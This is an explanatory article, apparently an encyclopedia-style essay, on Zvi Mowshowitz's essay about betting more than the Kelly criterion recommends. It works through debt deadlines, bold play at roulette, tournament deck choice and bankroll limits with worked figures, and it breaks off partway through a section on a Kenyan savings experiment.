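# Zvi Mowshowitz's "The Art of the Overbet": when committing beyond the safe amount pays

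## The Kelly criterion and what counts as betting too much

*The Art of the Overbet* is a short essay by Zvi Mowshowitz on how much to bet when the odds are in one's favour. He published it on 19 October 2018 on his blog, Don't Worry About the Vase, and on the forum LessWrong. Gamblers and some investors size their bets by the Kelly criterion, a rule from 1956, and usually consider any larger bet a mistake. Mowshowitz argues that the rule depends on assumptions that often fail, and that people should sometimes bet far more than it allows. He has in mind situations where not winning is catastrophic, or where losing is acceptable, impossible or inevitable.

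Mowshowitz has sized bets for a living. According to a profile by a former teammate on the podcast *Think Like A Game Designer*, he managed risk as a sports bookmaker and traded at firms such as Jane Street. The essay also draws on two periods when he bet on sports with his own money. He played the card game Magic: The Gathering professionally too, and Magic.gg's *Class of: 2007*, a page of the game's Hall of Fame, records his win at the 2001 Pro Tour in Tokyo. There is little published criticism of the essay, which has six comments on LessWrong. Most of the opposition to its argument comes from a wider dispute over whether betting more than the Kelly criterion recommends ever makes sense.

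### Why repeated bets lead to a logarithm

A bankroll is the money, or other resource, that someone sets aside for a series of bets. Suppose each bet wins with probability p and loses with probability q = 1 − p, and that a win pays b units of profit per unit staked. The edge, meaning the average profit per unit staked, is then bp − q. If the bettor stakes a fraction f of the current bankroll every time, a win multiplies the bankroll by 1 + bf and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. After W wins and L losses, a starting bankroll V₀ has become

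V = V₀ × (1 + bf)^W × (1 − f)^L

Because the results multiply, a gain and a loss of the same percentage do not cancel: $100 that falls by half and then rises by half ends at $75. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and over many bets the share of wins settles near p. The average growth per bet therefore settles near

g(f) = p ln(1 + bf) + q ln(1 − f)

This is the growth rate, the expected logarithm of the factor by which one bet multiplies the bankroll. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, proposed that a gambler should choose the stake that makes it as large as possible. The slope of g is zero where pb/(1 + bf) = q/(1 − f), and solving for f gives the formula that Thorp (2006), in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market*, states for uneven payoffs:

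f* = (bp − q)/b

The Kelly stake is the edge divided by the odds, so two bets with the same edge can deserve very different stakes. In his Stanford-hosted notes *The Kelly Criterion*, Ben Lynn compares a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, at even money, with a loaded die that shows a six 20% of the time, at 5 to 1. Both bets make an average profit of 20 cents per dollar staked. The Kelly stake is 20% of the bankroll on the coin but only 4% on the die, because the die bet loses four times in five.

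The figures below show the growth rate for the coin at various stakes, and how much a bettor who starts with $100 has after winning the expected 60 of 100 flips.

| Stake | Growth rate per bet | $100 after 60 wins and 40 losses |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (half Kelly) | 0.0150 | $450 |
| 20% (full Kelly) | 0.0201 | $749 |
| 30% | 0.0147 | $437 |
| 38.9% | 0 | $100 |
| 40% (twice Kelly) | −0.0024 | $78 |

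Gamblers often say that betting twice the Kelly stake gives no growth, which is a good approximation when the edge is small. For an even-money bet, replacing ln(1 + f) by f − f²/2 and ln(1 − f) by −f − f²/2 turns the growth rate into (p − q)f − f²/2, which returns to zero at exactly twice the Kelly stake. On the 60% coin, the true growth rate reaches zero slightly sooner, at a stake of 38.9%. Thorp calculates that for a 53% coin, where full Kelly is 6%, it reaches zero at 11.97%. Anyone who keeps staking more than the zero-growth amount will almost surely see the bankroll shrink toward nothing, however favourable the coin. On the 60% coin, staking 10% reduces the growth rate by a quarter and makes the swings much smaller, while staking 30% reduces growth slightly more and makes the swings larger. This is why most practical advice favours betting too little over betting too much.

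### Eight conditions, and which way each one pushes

Mowshowitz (2018) introduced the rule to the same readers in *The Kelly criterion*, four days before the essay on overbetting. He listed eight conditions under which staking full Kelly is correct, and said that at least seven of them almost never hold. He did not group them by whether full Kelly is too large or too small a bet when they fail, but most are easy to classify that way.

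| Full Kelly assumes that | In practice | Effect on the stake |
|---|---|---|
| Only long-run growth of the bankroll matters | Extra money loses its value more slowly than the rule implies | Higher |
| Losing the whole bankroll is infinitely bad | The bettor survives it | Higher |
| There are no fixed costs | Time and expenses make a tiny bankroll hardly worth having | Higher |
| Bets have no minimum or maximum size | Every market has a ceiling | Either way |
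| Favourable bets will never run out | Opportunities are finite, and so are lives | Higher |
| Only wagers change the bankroll | People can add money that they earn elsewhere | Higher |
| The bettor can bear the swings | Most people cannot | Lower |
| The bettor knows the edge exactly | Nobody does | Lower |

A minimum bet forces someone with a small bankroll to stake more than the Kelly fraction or stop playing. A maximum bet limits the value of growing a bankroll further, which is a reason to protect one that is already near the cap.

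The supply of future bets matters because Kelly's advantage over other stakes can take a very long time to show. Thorp points out that on a single flip of a favourable coin, any stake above Kelly comes out ahead of Kelly whenever the bet wins, which is more than half the time. By his figures for a 51% coin, a bettor who stakes the Kelly fraction of 2% leads a rival at 3% by only half a standard deviation after 10,000 flips, which means roughly a 69% chance of being in front. A lead of two standard deviations takes 160,000 flips.

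Mowshowitz treats Kelly as an upper bound for someone growing a bankroll that cannot be replenished, and calls 25% to 50% of it the sane range. His main reason is that a bettor who overestimates the edge can turn a winning game into a losing one, a point SimonM later developed in *Never Go Full Kelly*. Full Kelly is volatile even when the edge is known exactly. *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* (Ziemba, 2016) reports 1,000 simulated runs of 700 bets, with a 14% edge on each bet and a starting bankroll of 1,000. The median full-Kelly bettor finished with 17,269 and the median half-Kelly bettor with 8,043. But 84 of the full-Kelly runs ended with half the starting money or less, compared with 10 at half Kelly, and the worst full-Kelly run ended with 18.

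Mowshowitz therefore concludes that one should bet well below Kelly or far above it, and seldom at it. A cautious bettor still wants growth but bets less than Kelly because he is unsure of his edge and his nerves. Once the other assumptions no longer hold, growth is not the aim, and the Kelly fraction is not even a useful starting point.

This is a sensible rule of thumb, but it doesn't always hold, and it is easy to find cases where the best stake lies between Kelly and the whole bankroll. Take a bettor whose utility (how much an outcome is worth to them, as distinct from its amount in money) rises with the square root of wealth, so that four times the money is worth twice as much. On the 60% coin, this bettor should stake 38.5% of the bankroll, which is nearly double Kelly and gives almost no long-run growth. If the same bettor lowers the estimated chance of heads from 60% to 55% to allow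 for overconfidence, the best stake drops to 19.8%, almost exactly full Kelly on the original estimate. The two kinds of failure can therefore cancel, so that the plain formula gives about the right stake even though the assumptions used to derive it don't hold.

Mowshowitz describes two categories, first going far over Kelly and then responsibly growing a bankroll. He mistakenly says he will now cover "the second category", which can confuse a reader because everything that follows is about the first.

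### Whether the rule needs logarithmic utility

The Kelly criterion maximises the expected logarithm of money. Economists also use the logarithm as a guess at how much money is worth to its owner. Under logarithmic utility, every doubling of wealth adds the same benefit. People who argue about overbetting disagree over whether the Kelly criterion depends on that guess. If it does, anyone with a different utility function has a reason to bet a different amount.

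The disagreement is decades older than the essay. Ziemba cites objections from as early as 1963 by the economist Paul Samuelson, a long-time critic of the rule. It came up again in the comments under the essay, where a commenter called uncomputable suggested dropping the gambling story and maximising "expected log utility", which would give the right answer when one must win or die. Another commenter, gjm, replied that the Kelly criterion maximises the expected logarithm of money, and that utility follows roughly the same curve largely by coincidence. gjm also argued that ordinary expected utility handles the win-or-die case, and gjm is right. A debtor who will die unless he pays in full gains nothing from holding nine-tenths of the sum. But the logarithm of his money is much higher at nine-tenths than at one-tenth, so maximising its expected value would lead him to protect money that cannot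 save him.

Kelly made a similar argument in 1956. He used the logarithm because logarithms add up over repeated bets and the law of large numbers applies to sums. This reason, he wrote, "has nothing to do with the value function" that the gambler attaches to money. He also described a case in which his rule does not apply. A gambler's wife allows him to bet one dollar a week but not to reinvest his winnings. Nothing compounds, so he should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest average return.

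A gambler who applies that advice when winnings do compound will almost certainly go broke. On the 60% coin, each dollar staked returns $1.20 on average, so a bettor who wants the highest average wealth stakes everything on every flip. After ten flips, the average result from $100 is $619, against $148 for the full-Kelly bettor. But the all-in bettor has a 99.4% chance of being broke by then, and the average comes entirely from the 0.6% chance of holding $102,400. After 100 flips, the average exceeds $8 billion, and the chance of having anything at all is below one in 10²². The full-Kelly bettor, who maximises growth rate rather than average wealth, has a growth rate of 0.0201 per flip, while the all-in bettor's is minus infinity.

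In *Kelly isn't (just) about logarithmic utility* (2021), SimonM thinks the prospect of many more flips is central to whether an all-in bettor has a reason to stop. He borrows an example from Ole Peters, who argues that people should average over time instead of over possible outcomes. A stock rises 50% or falls 40% with equal chance. It gains 5% on average, yet one rise and one fall turn $100 into $90. Someone who keeps a tenth of their money in the stock and rebalances has about $100.80 after the same rise and fall. SimonM argues that Kelly betting accounts for the loss from repeated ups and downs, and that it can appeal even to people who have never thought about their utility, because it reaches a distant target fastest and no other strategy can be ahead of it more than half the time.

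Abram Demski replied in *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility* (2021) that, for independent bets, the average of the product of returns equals the product of the average returns. Taking the highest average return at each step therefore gives the highest average wealth at the end, however many steps there are. If betting everything looks mad over a thousand flips, the mistake is treating utility as proportional to money, which is also a mistake for a single flip.

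Demski then considers the fallback arguments for Kelly betting. It maximises median wealth in the long run, but someone who cared only about the median wouldn't care how bad the worst 49% of outcomes were. Peters's time average favours Kelly because Peters chooses to average the ratio of each day's wealth to the previous day's, which looks to Demski much like taking a logarithm without giving a reason. Demski had also hoped to show that a long enough series of bets would push almost anyone toward logarithmic preferences, but he gave that up when he learned that the economist Jan Mossin had proved that some other utility functions don't change however many bets follow. He does accept one argument that needs no logarithm, which is that a person may want to be richer than everyone else.

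Demski is right on the logic. The properties that SimonM lists are theorems, true whatever anyone wants, but a theorem about growth gives a reason to act only to someone who cares about growth. Even Ziemba, who defends Kelly betting, concedes to Samuelson that the rule maximises expected utility only for people whose utility is logarithmic. In practice, SimonM and Demski disagree less than their titles suggest. SimonM added the "(just)" to his title after publication, and explained that he does not know his own utility function but knows he wants to act in ways he can repeat without ruin. Demski still thinks Kelly is a decent rule of thumb, because human utility seems roughly logarithmic on other evidence. The dispute continued in 2023, when *Kelly betting vs expectation maximization* again called the logarithm a mere mathematical trick for finding the best time average.

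So a low growth rate does not prove that a large stake is foolish unless the bettor wants growth. A high average return justifies the stake only if the bettor values the billionth dollar as much as the first.

### Two senses of "overbet"

Arithmetically, an overbet is any stake larger than the Kelly fraction of the resource being counted. People also use the word as a criticism, and the criticism is sometimes fair.

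The criticism that someone bet too much is fair when the stake is too large for what the bettor wants. Lynn describes an experiment in which Victor Haghani and Richard Dewey gave 61 people with financial or quantitative training $25 each and half an hour, enough for about 300 flips, to bet on a simulated coin that landed heads 60% of the time. Payouts stopped at $250. Lynn says about 95% of the players should have reached that limit by following Kelly, but only 21% did, and 28% lost everything. The players had no debt to clear by the end of the session and no other use for the stake, so they had no reason to bet so much.

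A stake can also seem too large only because the formula omits some of the bettor's aims or resources. Maximizing the growth rate, for example, ignores the aims of the debtor who must pay in full. *Kelly Criterion is for Cowards* (2026) gives an example of omitted resources, using an even-money game that the player wins three times in four. Full Kelly is to bet half of one's wealth. If the player also expects future earnings worth 20% of current wealth, half of the total is 60% of the money in hand. If future earnings exceed current wealth, the same rule means betting every dollar in the bank.

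Mowshowitz asks when someone should engage in "what appears to be massive over betting". The word "appears" matters to much of his argument, because he is writing about bets that look too large when the bankroll is miscounted. But how much to correct the count depends on the person. In the comments on *Kelly Criterion is for Cowards*, its author grants that a 65-year-old whose savings dwarf any future income should bet close to ordinary Kelly. If that person bets all their savings on the same game, the stake is too large even when the bankroll is counted correctly.

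## When only reaching a target counts: debts, deadlines and top-heavy prizes

Mowshowitz's first case for overbetting is when someone must reach a fixed sum by a deadline. His main example comes from the film *Rounders*, whose hero owes the Russian mob $15,000 and has raised only $10,000. The day before the debt is due, he takes the money to the creditor's poker club and asks for a game. Mowshowitz approves, on the principle "Either don't play, or don't hold back."

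The argument has three premises. First, the debtor faces a threshold payoff, so reaching the target is worth a great deal and missing it by a little is no better than missing it by a lot. Second, he has a deadline, so he can't wait for a small edge to compound. Third, keeping the $10,000 is safe but certain to miss the target. If all three hold, any bet with some chance of reaching $15,000 is better than not betting. But the premises don't determine how much he should bet, and "don't hold back" is poor advice on that point.

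They also fail easily. If the creditor would take $10,000 now and the rest next month, the debtor has good reason to keep what he has. Mowshowitz rules this out by supposing that the debtor has no better options and won't flee. People saving toward a target seldom face such a sharp cutoff, which is why *Hedging goals* (Krabichler and Wunsch, 2023) extends the mathematics of reaching a sum by a deadline to investors with different degrees of risk aversion.

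### The debt at the roulette table

Suppose the debtor bets on red at an American roulette wheel, where red wins 18 times in 38 and pays even money. This bet loses money on average, so the Kelly stake is zero and any amount he bets is an overbet.

One plan is bold play: at each turn, he stakes the smaller of what he has and what he still needs. He starts by staking $5,000. A win clears the debt. After a loss he stakes the other $5,000, and a win then puts him back at $10,000, where he began. If w is 18/38 and P is his chance of success, then

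P = w + (1 − w) × w × P, so P = w / (1 − w(1 − w)) = 0.631

| Plan at roulette | Chance of reaching $15,000 | Average total staked |
|---|---|---|
| Bold play | 63.1% | $10,200 |
| All $10,000 on one spin | 47.4% | $10,000 |
| $100 a spin | 0.5% | $188,500 |

The last column explains most of the difference. The casino keeps an average of 5.3 cents of every dollar staked, and someone betting $100 a spin keeps restaking the same money until the house has nearly all of it. At a fair table, no plan could succeed more than 66.7% of the time, because the debtor's average result would stay at $10,000, which is two-thirds of $15,000. Bold play comes within four percentage points of that maximum.

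Staking everything at once loses slightly less money to the house edge, on average, than bold play, but a win leaves the debtor with $20,000 when he needs only $15,000. Trying for the extra $5,000, which he has no use for, lowers his chance of survival by 16 percentage points.

In the 1960s, the mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage proved that when an even-money bet wins less than half the time, no strategy has a better chance of eventually reaching the goal than bold play (Schweinsberg, 2018, *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted*). *Controlling a Process to a Goal in Finite Time* proves that bold play is still optimal under a short time limit in continuous-time versions of unfavourable red-and-black and roulette.

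Bold play may no longer be best if the casino caps each stake. Suppose the cap is between a quarter and a third of the target, and the gambler has just under half the target. Schweinsberg describes how a gambler who bets the maximum and loses may then need four wins to reach the target, while one who bets very slightly less and loses needs only three. When wins are rare enough, the smaller bet is better. Schweinsberg's own theorem is that if the cap is an irrational fraction of the target, a bet below the bold stake always does better from at least one bankroll.

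The Dubins and Savage theorem also assumes that the gambler can only make one kind of bet, but a real wheel offers others. The debtor could back a single number at 35 to 1, each time staking just enough to reach $15,000 if it comes up. His first stake would be only $143, and if the table accepted his bets he would succeed about 65% of the time, slightly more often than with bold play on red. On average he would stake about $5,700 in total. Large stakes help at a bad table because the gambler wagers less money in total to reach the target, and he should use long odds when they let him wager even less.

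### A favourable game and a short clock

If the debtor instead has a small edge, winning 52% of even-money bets, he can reach $15,000 more than 99.9% of the time by betting $100 at a time, though this takes about 1,250 bets on average. A single $5,000 bet succeeds 52% of the time, and continuing with bold play after a loss raises that to 69%. Bold play is therefore a much worse choice if he has time to make the small bets.

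Ekhad and Zeilberger (2011), in *How to Gamble If You're In a Hurry*, state this other half of the theory, that a gambler in a favourable game with no time limit should always make the smallest bet. They then measure how much longer safe play takes. In their example, a player has $100, wants $200 and wins 60% of even-money bets. Bold play, a single $100 bet, succeeds 60% of the time. Betting $1 at a time makes success almost certain but takes about 500 rounds. Staking roughly a tenth of the bankroll, which is half Kelly in this game, succeeds 99.99% of the time in about 45 rounds.

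That is fast enough for most people in a hurry. The same paper also tested switching from these fractional stakes to bold play once the player's money passed a certain level. Switching at $160 saved about one round on average, but switching too early lowered the chance of success and made the game last longer.

A fixed deadline calls for a different calculation. Ekhad and Zeilberger imagine a loan shark who will kill the debtor after a set number of rounds unless he has the full sum, and they find the best stakes by working backwards. With one round left, the debtor picks the bet most likely to get him to that sum. They then work out the best bet for each earlier round in turn.

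At even money, the debtor can plan his bets so that $10,000 becomes $15,000 in up to two-thirds of the possible sequences of wins and losses, and he can choose which ones. Three bets have eight possible sequences, so he can cover five. He should choose those with the most wins: the one with three wins, all three with two, and one of those with a single win. A fair coin would produce one of these five 62.5% of the time, and his 52% coin does so 65% of the time. With more bets, his chance of reaching $15,000 rises further.

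Browne (1999), in *Reaching goals by a deadline*, solved the continuous version, in which an investor can adjust a portfolio at every moment. Ignoring interest, the best achievable chance of turning x into b within T periods is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(x/b) + θ√T)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a normal bell curve that lies below z, and θ is the average profit per period divided by its standard deviation, both per unit staked. For the 52% coin, θ is about 0.04. With 100 bets available, the sum in the brackets is 0.43 + 0.40 = 0.83, and 80% of the curve lies below that point. The table applies the same reasoning to other deadlines and ignores minimum bets.

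| Bets before the deadline | Best first stake | Chance of reaching $15,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5,000 | 52% |
| 10 | about $1,700 | 71% |
| 100 | about $550 | 80% |
| 1,000 | about $170 | 96% |

Full Kelly on the first bet would be $400, so the debtor should start above Kelly if he has time for fewer than about 185 bets and below it if he has time for more. His life depends on the money in either case, so high stakes alone don't justify an overbet, but a short deadline does if he has an edge. The best bet sizes in this calculation are the same for a 51% coin as for a 55% one, which helps a debtor who knows he has an edge but not how big it is.

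This weakens the case for overbetting in the *Rounders* scene. The hero is a strong poker player who might play a few hundred hands in a long night. Poker hands aren't coin flips, and their stakes vary, but if he has a real edge, his best plan could be to play fairly carefully for most of the night and raise the stakes only if he is still short of his target toward morning.

### The founder in Las Vegas

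In Mowshowitz's second example, the founder of UPS could not make payroll, flew to Las Vegas, bet everything on black and won. The commenter beriukay pointed out that the founder was really Fred Smith of FedEx, who played blackjack to pay a fuel bill.

The published accounts support the correction. According to Priceonomics, which draws on a memoir by the company's chief operating officer, Roger Frock, fuel suppliers wanted $24,000 in advance every Monday, and one weekend the company looked unable to pay. On Monday Frock found $32,000 in the account, and Smith told him he had won $27,000 in Las Vegas. HuffPost, citing the same memoir, says Smith had taken the company's last $5,000 to the blackjack table. Together the stake and the winnings equal the $32,000 in the account, though both accounts depend on Frock's memory.

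If the planes would have been grounded without fuel, the company's last $5,000 was worth very little unless it became $24,000 by Monday, so the payoff had a threshold and a deadline. The chance of reaching that target is at most 5 in 24, or 21%, at a fair table, and lower at an unfavourable one. About four of every five founders who tried this would have failed, and hardly anyone would repeat their stories, because their companies would not have become famous.

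So Smith's win is not evidence that he chose well. A one-in-five chance may still have been worth taking if the company was otherwise certain to collapse, but it is unclear how close to collapse it was. Fox Business quotes Smith as saying that the $27,000 "wasn't decisive" (*How Fred Smith rescued FedEx from bankruptcy by playing blackjack*). He later raised another $11 million.

### Choosing a deck when only the top places pay

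The third example comes from Mowshowitz's own profession. Prizes at Magic tournaments go overwhelmingly to the top finishers, so he argues that players often bring a "safe" deck when they should bring a risky one. Winning half the rounds earns nothing, the same as losing them all, and winning three-quarters usually earns very little compared with winning the event.

Suppose a tournament has ten rounds and only players with at least nine wins get a prize. A safe deck wins 55% of its matches whatever decks the other players bring. A risky deck wins 70% of its matches if its player correctly guesses which decks the others will bring and 40% if not, with the two equally likely. Both decks win 5.5 matches on average.

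| Wins needed for the prize | Safe deck | Risky deck |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 73.8% | 66.0% |
| 6 | 50.4% | 50.8% |
| 7 | 26.6% | 35.2% |
| 9 | 2.3% | 7.5% |

The risky deck more than triples the chance of nine wins. It could be the right choice even if it were worse on average. A deck equally likely to win 65% or 35% of its matches averages 50%, but gets nine wins 4.3% of the time. Variance, or how widely the results spread around their average, helps when the target is above what the player can expect. It hurts when the target is below that, so the safe deck is better if there is a flat prize for anyone who wins at least half their matches.

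Mowshowitz writes that "Extra variance is great", but it helps only if the luck carries over from round to round. If the risky deck's chance of winning were drawn afresh before every match, 70% or 40% with equal probability, it would win each match 55% of the time and reach nine wins 2.3% of the time, the same as the safe deck. Winning some games spectacularly and losing others badly doesn't help either, since a match counts only as a win or a loss. Useful variance comes from a deck that will be either well or badly suited to the whole event.

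### When a rival sets the deadline

Another commenter, yagudin, suggested a paper on the children's game "Guess Who?" as a formal model for the first half of the essay. Two players take turns asking yes-or-no questions to identify each other's secret character, and the first to narrow the candidates to one wins. Nica (2015), in *Optimal Strategy in "Guess Who?"*, proves that a player who is level or ahead should follow the usual advice and ask questions that split the remaining candidates in half, but a player who is far enough behind should not.

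Suppose it is your turn with 12 candidates left, and your opponent has 4. An even split leaves you with 6 candidates and a 16.7% chance of winning if both sides play well. Under Nica's theorem, the best question fits just 2 of the 12. One time in six the answer is yes, which leaves you with 2 candidates and a 75% chance of winning. Otherwise you still have 10, and your chance drops to 10%. Overall, you win 20.8% of the time.

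The boldest option is to name a single character, which wins immediately one time in twelve. But the overall chance of winning is 16.7%, the same as with the cautious even split. The best question depends on how many candidates the opponent has left, because that determines how far you need to catch up. Nica concludes that when companies race to bring a product to market, the leader should take no risks and the trailing company should take the smallest risk that lets it catch up. This is better advice than "don't hold back", and it agrees with the roulette result, where staking $5,000 beats staking $10,000.

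The model assumes that second place is worth nothing, that each side can see the other's progress and that both can choose how much risk to take. Nica offers the Moon race as a historical example. After Apollo 8 orbited the Moon in December 1968, the Soviet Union launched its N1 rocket in February 1969, although engineers had warned that it would probably fail. The rocket failed, and a second one exploded 13 days before the launch of Apollo 11. This fits the pattern of a trailing side taking risks to catch up, but we can't tell whether the gamble was well judged, because nobody knows what a slower programme would have achieved or how much the Soviet leadership valued coming second.

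### Whether people who are behind take more risk

Weightlifting is useful for studying this behaviour because athletes announce the weight they will attempt before they lift it, so researchers can see how much risk a lifter chose separately from whether the lift succeeded. Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, collected results for 3,763 athletes at the Olympics and the World and European Championships between 1990 and 2006. Their strictest comparisons examine how the same athlete's choices changed with rank during a single competition.

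Lifters who were behind attempted heavier weights. In sixth place they announced at least 1.8 kg more than in first, about half the usual increase from one attempt to the next. Each extra kilogram lowered the chance of success by about 1.2 percentage points, so the added risk was modest. Lifters also responded to the prizes. Announced weights differed most between first and second place, and between third place, the last to earn a medal, and fourth.

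Below sixth place, however, lifters took less additional risk, and from about seventeenth they took no more than the leader. If only medals counted, those far behind would have the most reason to gamble. Genakos and Pagliero point out that the lower a lifter ranks, the less likely he is to catch the leaders. Lifters may also value finishing twelfth rather than fifteenth, in which case the payoff doesn't depend only on reaching a target.

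The study shows that athletes respond to rank, but not that their gambles help them. A larger study of bench-press competitions, most of them amateur events without prize money, gives more reason to doubt that they do. *Reference Points, Risk-Taking Behavior, and Competitive Outcomes in Sequential Settings* (Nishihata and Otani, 2024) found that pressure from the nearest rivals, whether ranked above or below, led lifters to attempt heavier weights. They succeeded less often when they were trying to overtake someone, especially on the last attempt. But in simulated contests without this pressure, many lifters chose lighter weights and still succeeded less often, while others did better.

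The pattern also does not appear in every contest. *Leading-Effect, Risk-Taking and Sabotage in Two-Stage Tournaments* tested the prediction that competitors who are behind take more risk in the final stage because they have nothing to lose. It used a natural experiment with professional teams, who had clear incentives and started from unequal positions, and did not find the effect.

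## When the loss is small, limited or certain: fixed costs, other resources and retirement

The debtor and the tournament player overbet because a result short of their target is worth nothing to them. In Mowshowitz's other three cases, the bettor can afford to lose the stake. One gains little by staying in the game, another has most of his wealth in things other than money, and the third will lose the money anyway.

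### Paying the rent from the bankroll

On gambling forums, Mowshowitz often read posts by hard-working sports bettors who had bankrolls of around $50,000 and staked 1% to 3% of that on each game. In a good month their profit covered food and rent, but little was left over. He argues that they were bound to fail however well they picked winners, because they sized their bets to their bankroll and ignored the fixed cost of their time.

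Suppose such a bettor has $50,000 and makes 60 bets a month of $1,000 each. He wins 54% of them at the usual odds, which pay a $100 profit on a $110 stake. He makes an average of about $31 a bet, or $1,850 a month, and loses money in roughly two months out of five. If he needs $3,000 a month to live on, his bankroll shrinks by an average of $1,150 a month.

Full Kelly means staking 3.4% of the bankroll, or $1,700. This gives a growth rate of about 3.2% a month, or $1,580 on $50,000, which is too little to cover his bills. No other fixed fraction gives a higher growth rate, so none will support him for long. His best hope is to double the bankroll before his bills use it up, because $2,000 bets from $100,000 would earn about $3,700 a month. The table shows his approximate chance of doubling it before he goes broke, if he keeps his stake constant.

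| Stake per bet | Chance of reaching $100,000 | Average time until he doubles or goes broke |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 11% | 34 months |
| $1,700 (full Kelly) | 52% | 16 months |
| $3,200 | 62% | 4 to 5 months |
| $5,000 | 61% | 2 months |
| $1,000, with a job that pays the bills | 97% | 25 months |

Mowshowitz is right about the forum bettors. The cautious stake nearly always fails, and the best stake is almost twice the Kelly stake. But the bettor does far better if he can pay the rent some other way, and the argument is weakest where it assumes that he can't.

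A job also takes time, and some kinds of betting need all of a bettor's time. Mowshowitz told the podcaster Patrick McKenzie, in *Bet on it*, that he used to sit with eight bookmakers' sites open, wait for a well-informed one to change its odds, and bet at the others before they followed. Nobody could do that from a desk at work. He also says that edges in sports betting are a few percent at most, so a bettor who gives up his best opportunities may have no edge left.

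Doubling the bankroll may also be worth less than it seems, because bookmakers restrict customers who win, and a restricted bettor has little use for the extra money. Columbia Magazine's *The Alarming Consequences of Legal Sports Gambling* describes a bettor named Wagner who won a $50,000 bet on a basketball game at DraftKings and found the next day that he could stake no more than $100 on any NBA game.

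### What the ring-fence does and what boldness does

When Mowshowitz started betting on sports, he set aside a fixed sum and promised himself never to top it up. His bets were irresponsibly large by any Kelly-style formula. After the money had doubled a few times and the work was clearly worth his time, he cut his bets to a more conventional size. He later repeated the experiment to see whether he should return to betting, and lost everything he had set aside. He calls this "very good" because it let him move on.

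Here he both limited his total loss and made large bets within that limit. We can separate these policies by comparing a bettor who wins 54% of the time with one who wins only 50% and so has no edge. Each sets aside a sum and bets only from it, at the same odds as before, until he has doubled it or lost it.

| Stake | 54% bettor doubles the money | 50% bettor doubles the money | Average number of bets |
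|---|---|---|---|
| The whole sum, once | 54% (nearly doubles) | 50% (nearly doubles) | 1 |
| 10% of the original sum | 66% | 26% | about 100 |
| 2% of the original sum | 97% | under 1% | 1,100 to 1,500 |

The ring-fence makes the loss bearable whatever the stake. Larger bets end the experiment sooner but provide less evidence of whether the bettor has an edge, and a single all-in bet provides almost none. The 10% stake looks like a reasonable compromise for someone whose time is valuable, since it takes under two months at 60 bets a month, compared with about two years for the 2% stake.

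Mowshowitz accepts that he will never know whether he had an edge the second time, but he suspects that he was unlucky. He doesn't give the size of his stakes, but bad luck is quite possible, because even at 10% stakes a third of the bettors with a real edge lose the whole sum. He stopped because finding out whether he had an edge wasn't the best use of his time, and that reason holds either way.

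People who limit the money they risk can still lose a lot of time. Mowshowitz was chief executive of MetaMed, which researched medical questions for individual patients. It began with $500,000 from the investor Peter Thiel, according to HealthWorks Collective. Mowshowitz says he broke the start-up rule "fail fast" once, with MetaMed, and that it was an expensive mistake. He concludes that people must also limit their losses in time, emotion and relationships.

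It is less clear that stopping sooner was the right lesson. Mowshowitz told McKenzie that the product didn't fit its market and that the founders didn't understand marketing. In *Personalized Medicine For Real*, Sarah Constantin, a member of the founding team, puts much of the blame on a lack of focus. The company, which closed in 2015, pursued lifestyle advice for healthy people, automated diagnosis and access to experimental treatments, among other things. She thinks it should have concentrated on rare diseases, and that a company doing so could still succeed. If she is right, the founders might have done better to narrow the business than to close it sooner.

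A bettor who has lost the money he set aside knows he is finished, but a founder with money left in the bank has to judge whether the venture has failed, and he is probably the person least willing to say so. To fail fast, a founder therefore needs to cap spending and also decide in advance how long to continue and what result would justify going on.

### When cash is a small part of what someone has

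Mowshowitz calls his next case "Bet You Can't Lose". He illustrates it with the film *Defending Your Life*, whose hero paid over $2,000, a third of his money, to avoid a middle seat on an international flight. The film treats this as brave. Mowshowitz thinks the seat was a bad buy but not dangerous, because the man still had his health, his friends, his reputation and his ability to work.

If the hero had $6,000 in cash and future earnings worth $600,000, then $2,000 was a third of his cash but only a third of one percent of his cash and future earnings combined.

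But he can't pay this month's bills with wages he will earn in ten years. Suppose his car needs a $5,000 repair. He can pay for it if he has $6,000, but with only $4,000 he has to borrow, and if he can't borrow quickly he may lose a job he needs the car to get to. The expensive seat would then have cost him some of the future earnings that seemed to make it affordable.

Mowshowitz grants that the man in the film ran a small risk of a cash crisis, and he says the best reason to keep savings is to avoid needing money and not having it. He thinks most people underestimate how much time, peace of mind and goodwill they lose by borrowing, on top of the interest. He calls slack (resources held in reserve) "vital". So a person can count everything he has when asking whether he would recover from a loss, but only his cash when asking whether he could pay next month's bills. He has to be able to do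 both if he loses the bet, and losing a large bet would often leave him too little cash for the bills.

### When other people will claim the money

Mowshowitz adds that having no cash can be an advantage. He says that in some families and cultures, people are expected to spend or share any money they have, and the only acceptable excuse is having none. This effectively puts a high tax on saving. A risky bet might win enough for a big purchase or an escape from poverty, and if it loses, the money would have gone anyway. He sees the same pressure in start-ups, which can raise money or hire cheaply only if they have visibly spent everything.

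The tax alone doesn't justify the bet. Suppose relatives claim half of any cash a man holds. If he keeps $500, he ends up with $250. If he bets it on a fair coin, half the time he has $1,000 and keeps $500, and half the time he has nothing, so he still averages $250. Betting helps only if a win lets him buy something his relatives can't claim and he couldn't otherwise afford, such as a $1,000 sewing machine. This is another threshold payoff, and it depends on him spending the money before anyone asks for it.

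He may not have long before others claim the money. Carranza, Donald and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Tax*, quote the anthropologist Carol Stack on an American couple who inherited money in the 1970s or earlier. The news spread quickly among their relatives and friends, whose requests they couldn't refuse, and the money was gone within a month and a half. A large win attracts more attention than a small balance, so it could attract more claims too.

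An experiment in 26 villages in western Kenya measured how people respond to this pressure. Jakiela and Ozier (2015), in *Does Africa Need a Rotten Kin Theorem?*, gave each participant either 80 or 180 shillings, worth about $1 and $2.40. Participants divided the money between safe, secret savings and a risky investment with a 50% chance of paying five times the stake and a 50% chance of paying nothing. Some had to announce to the village how much they had invested and won. Anyone who received 180 shillings could hide the extra 100 by investing no more than 80.

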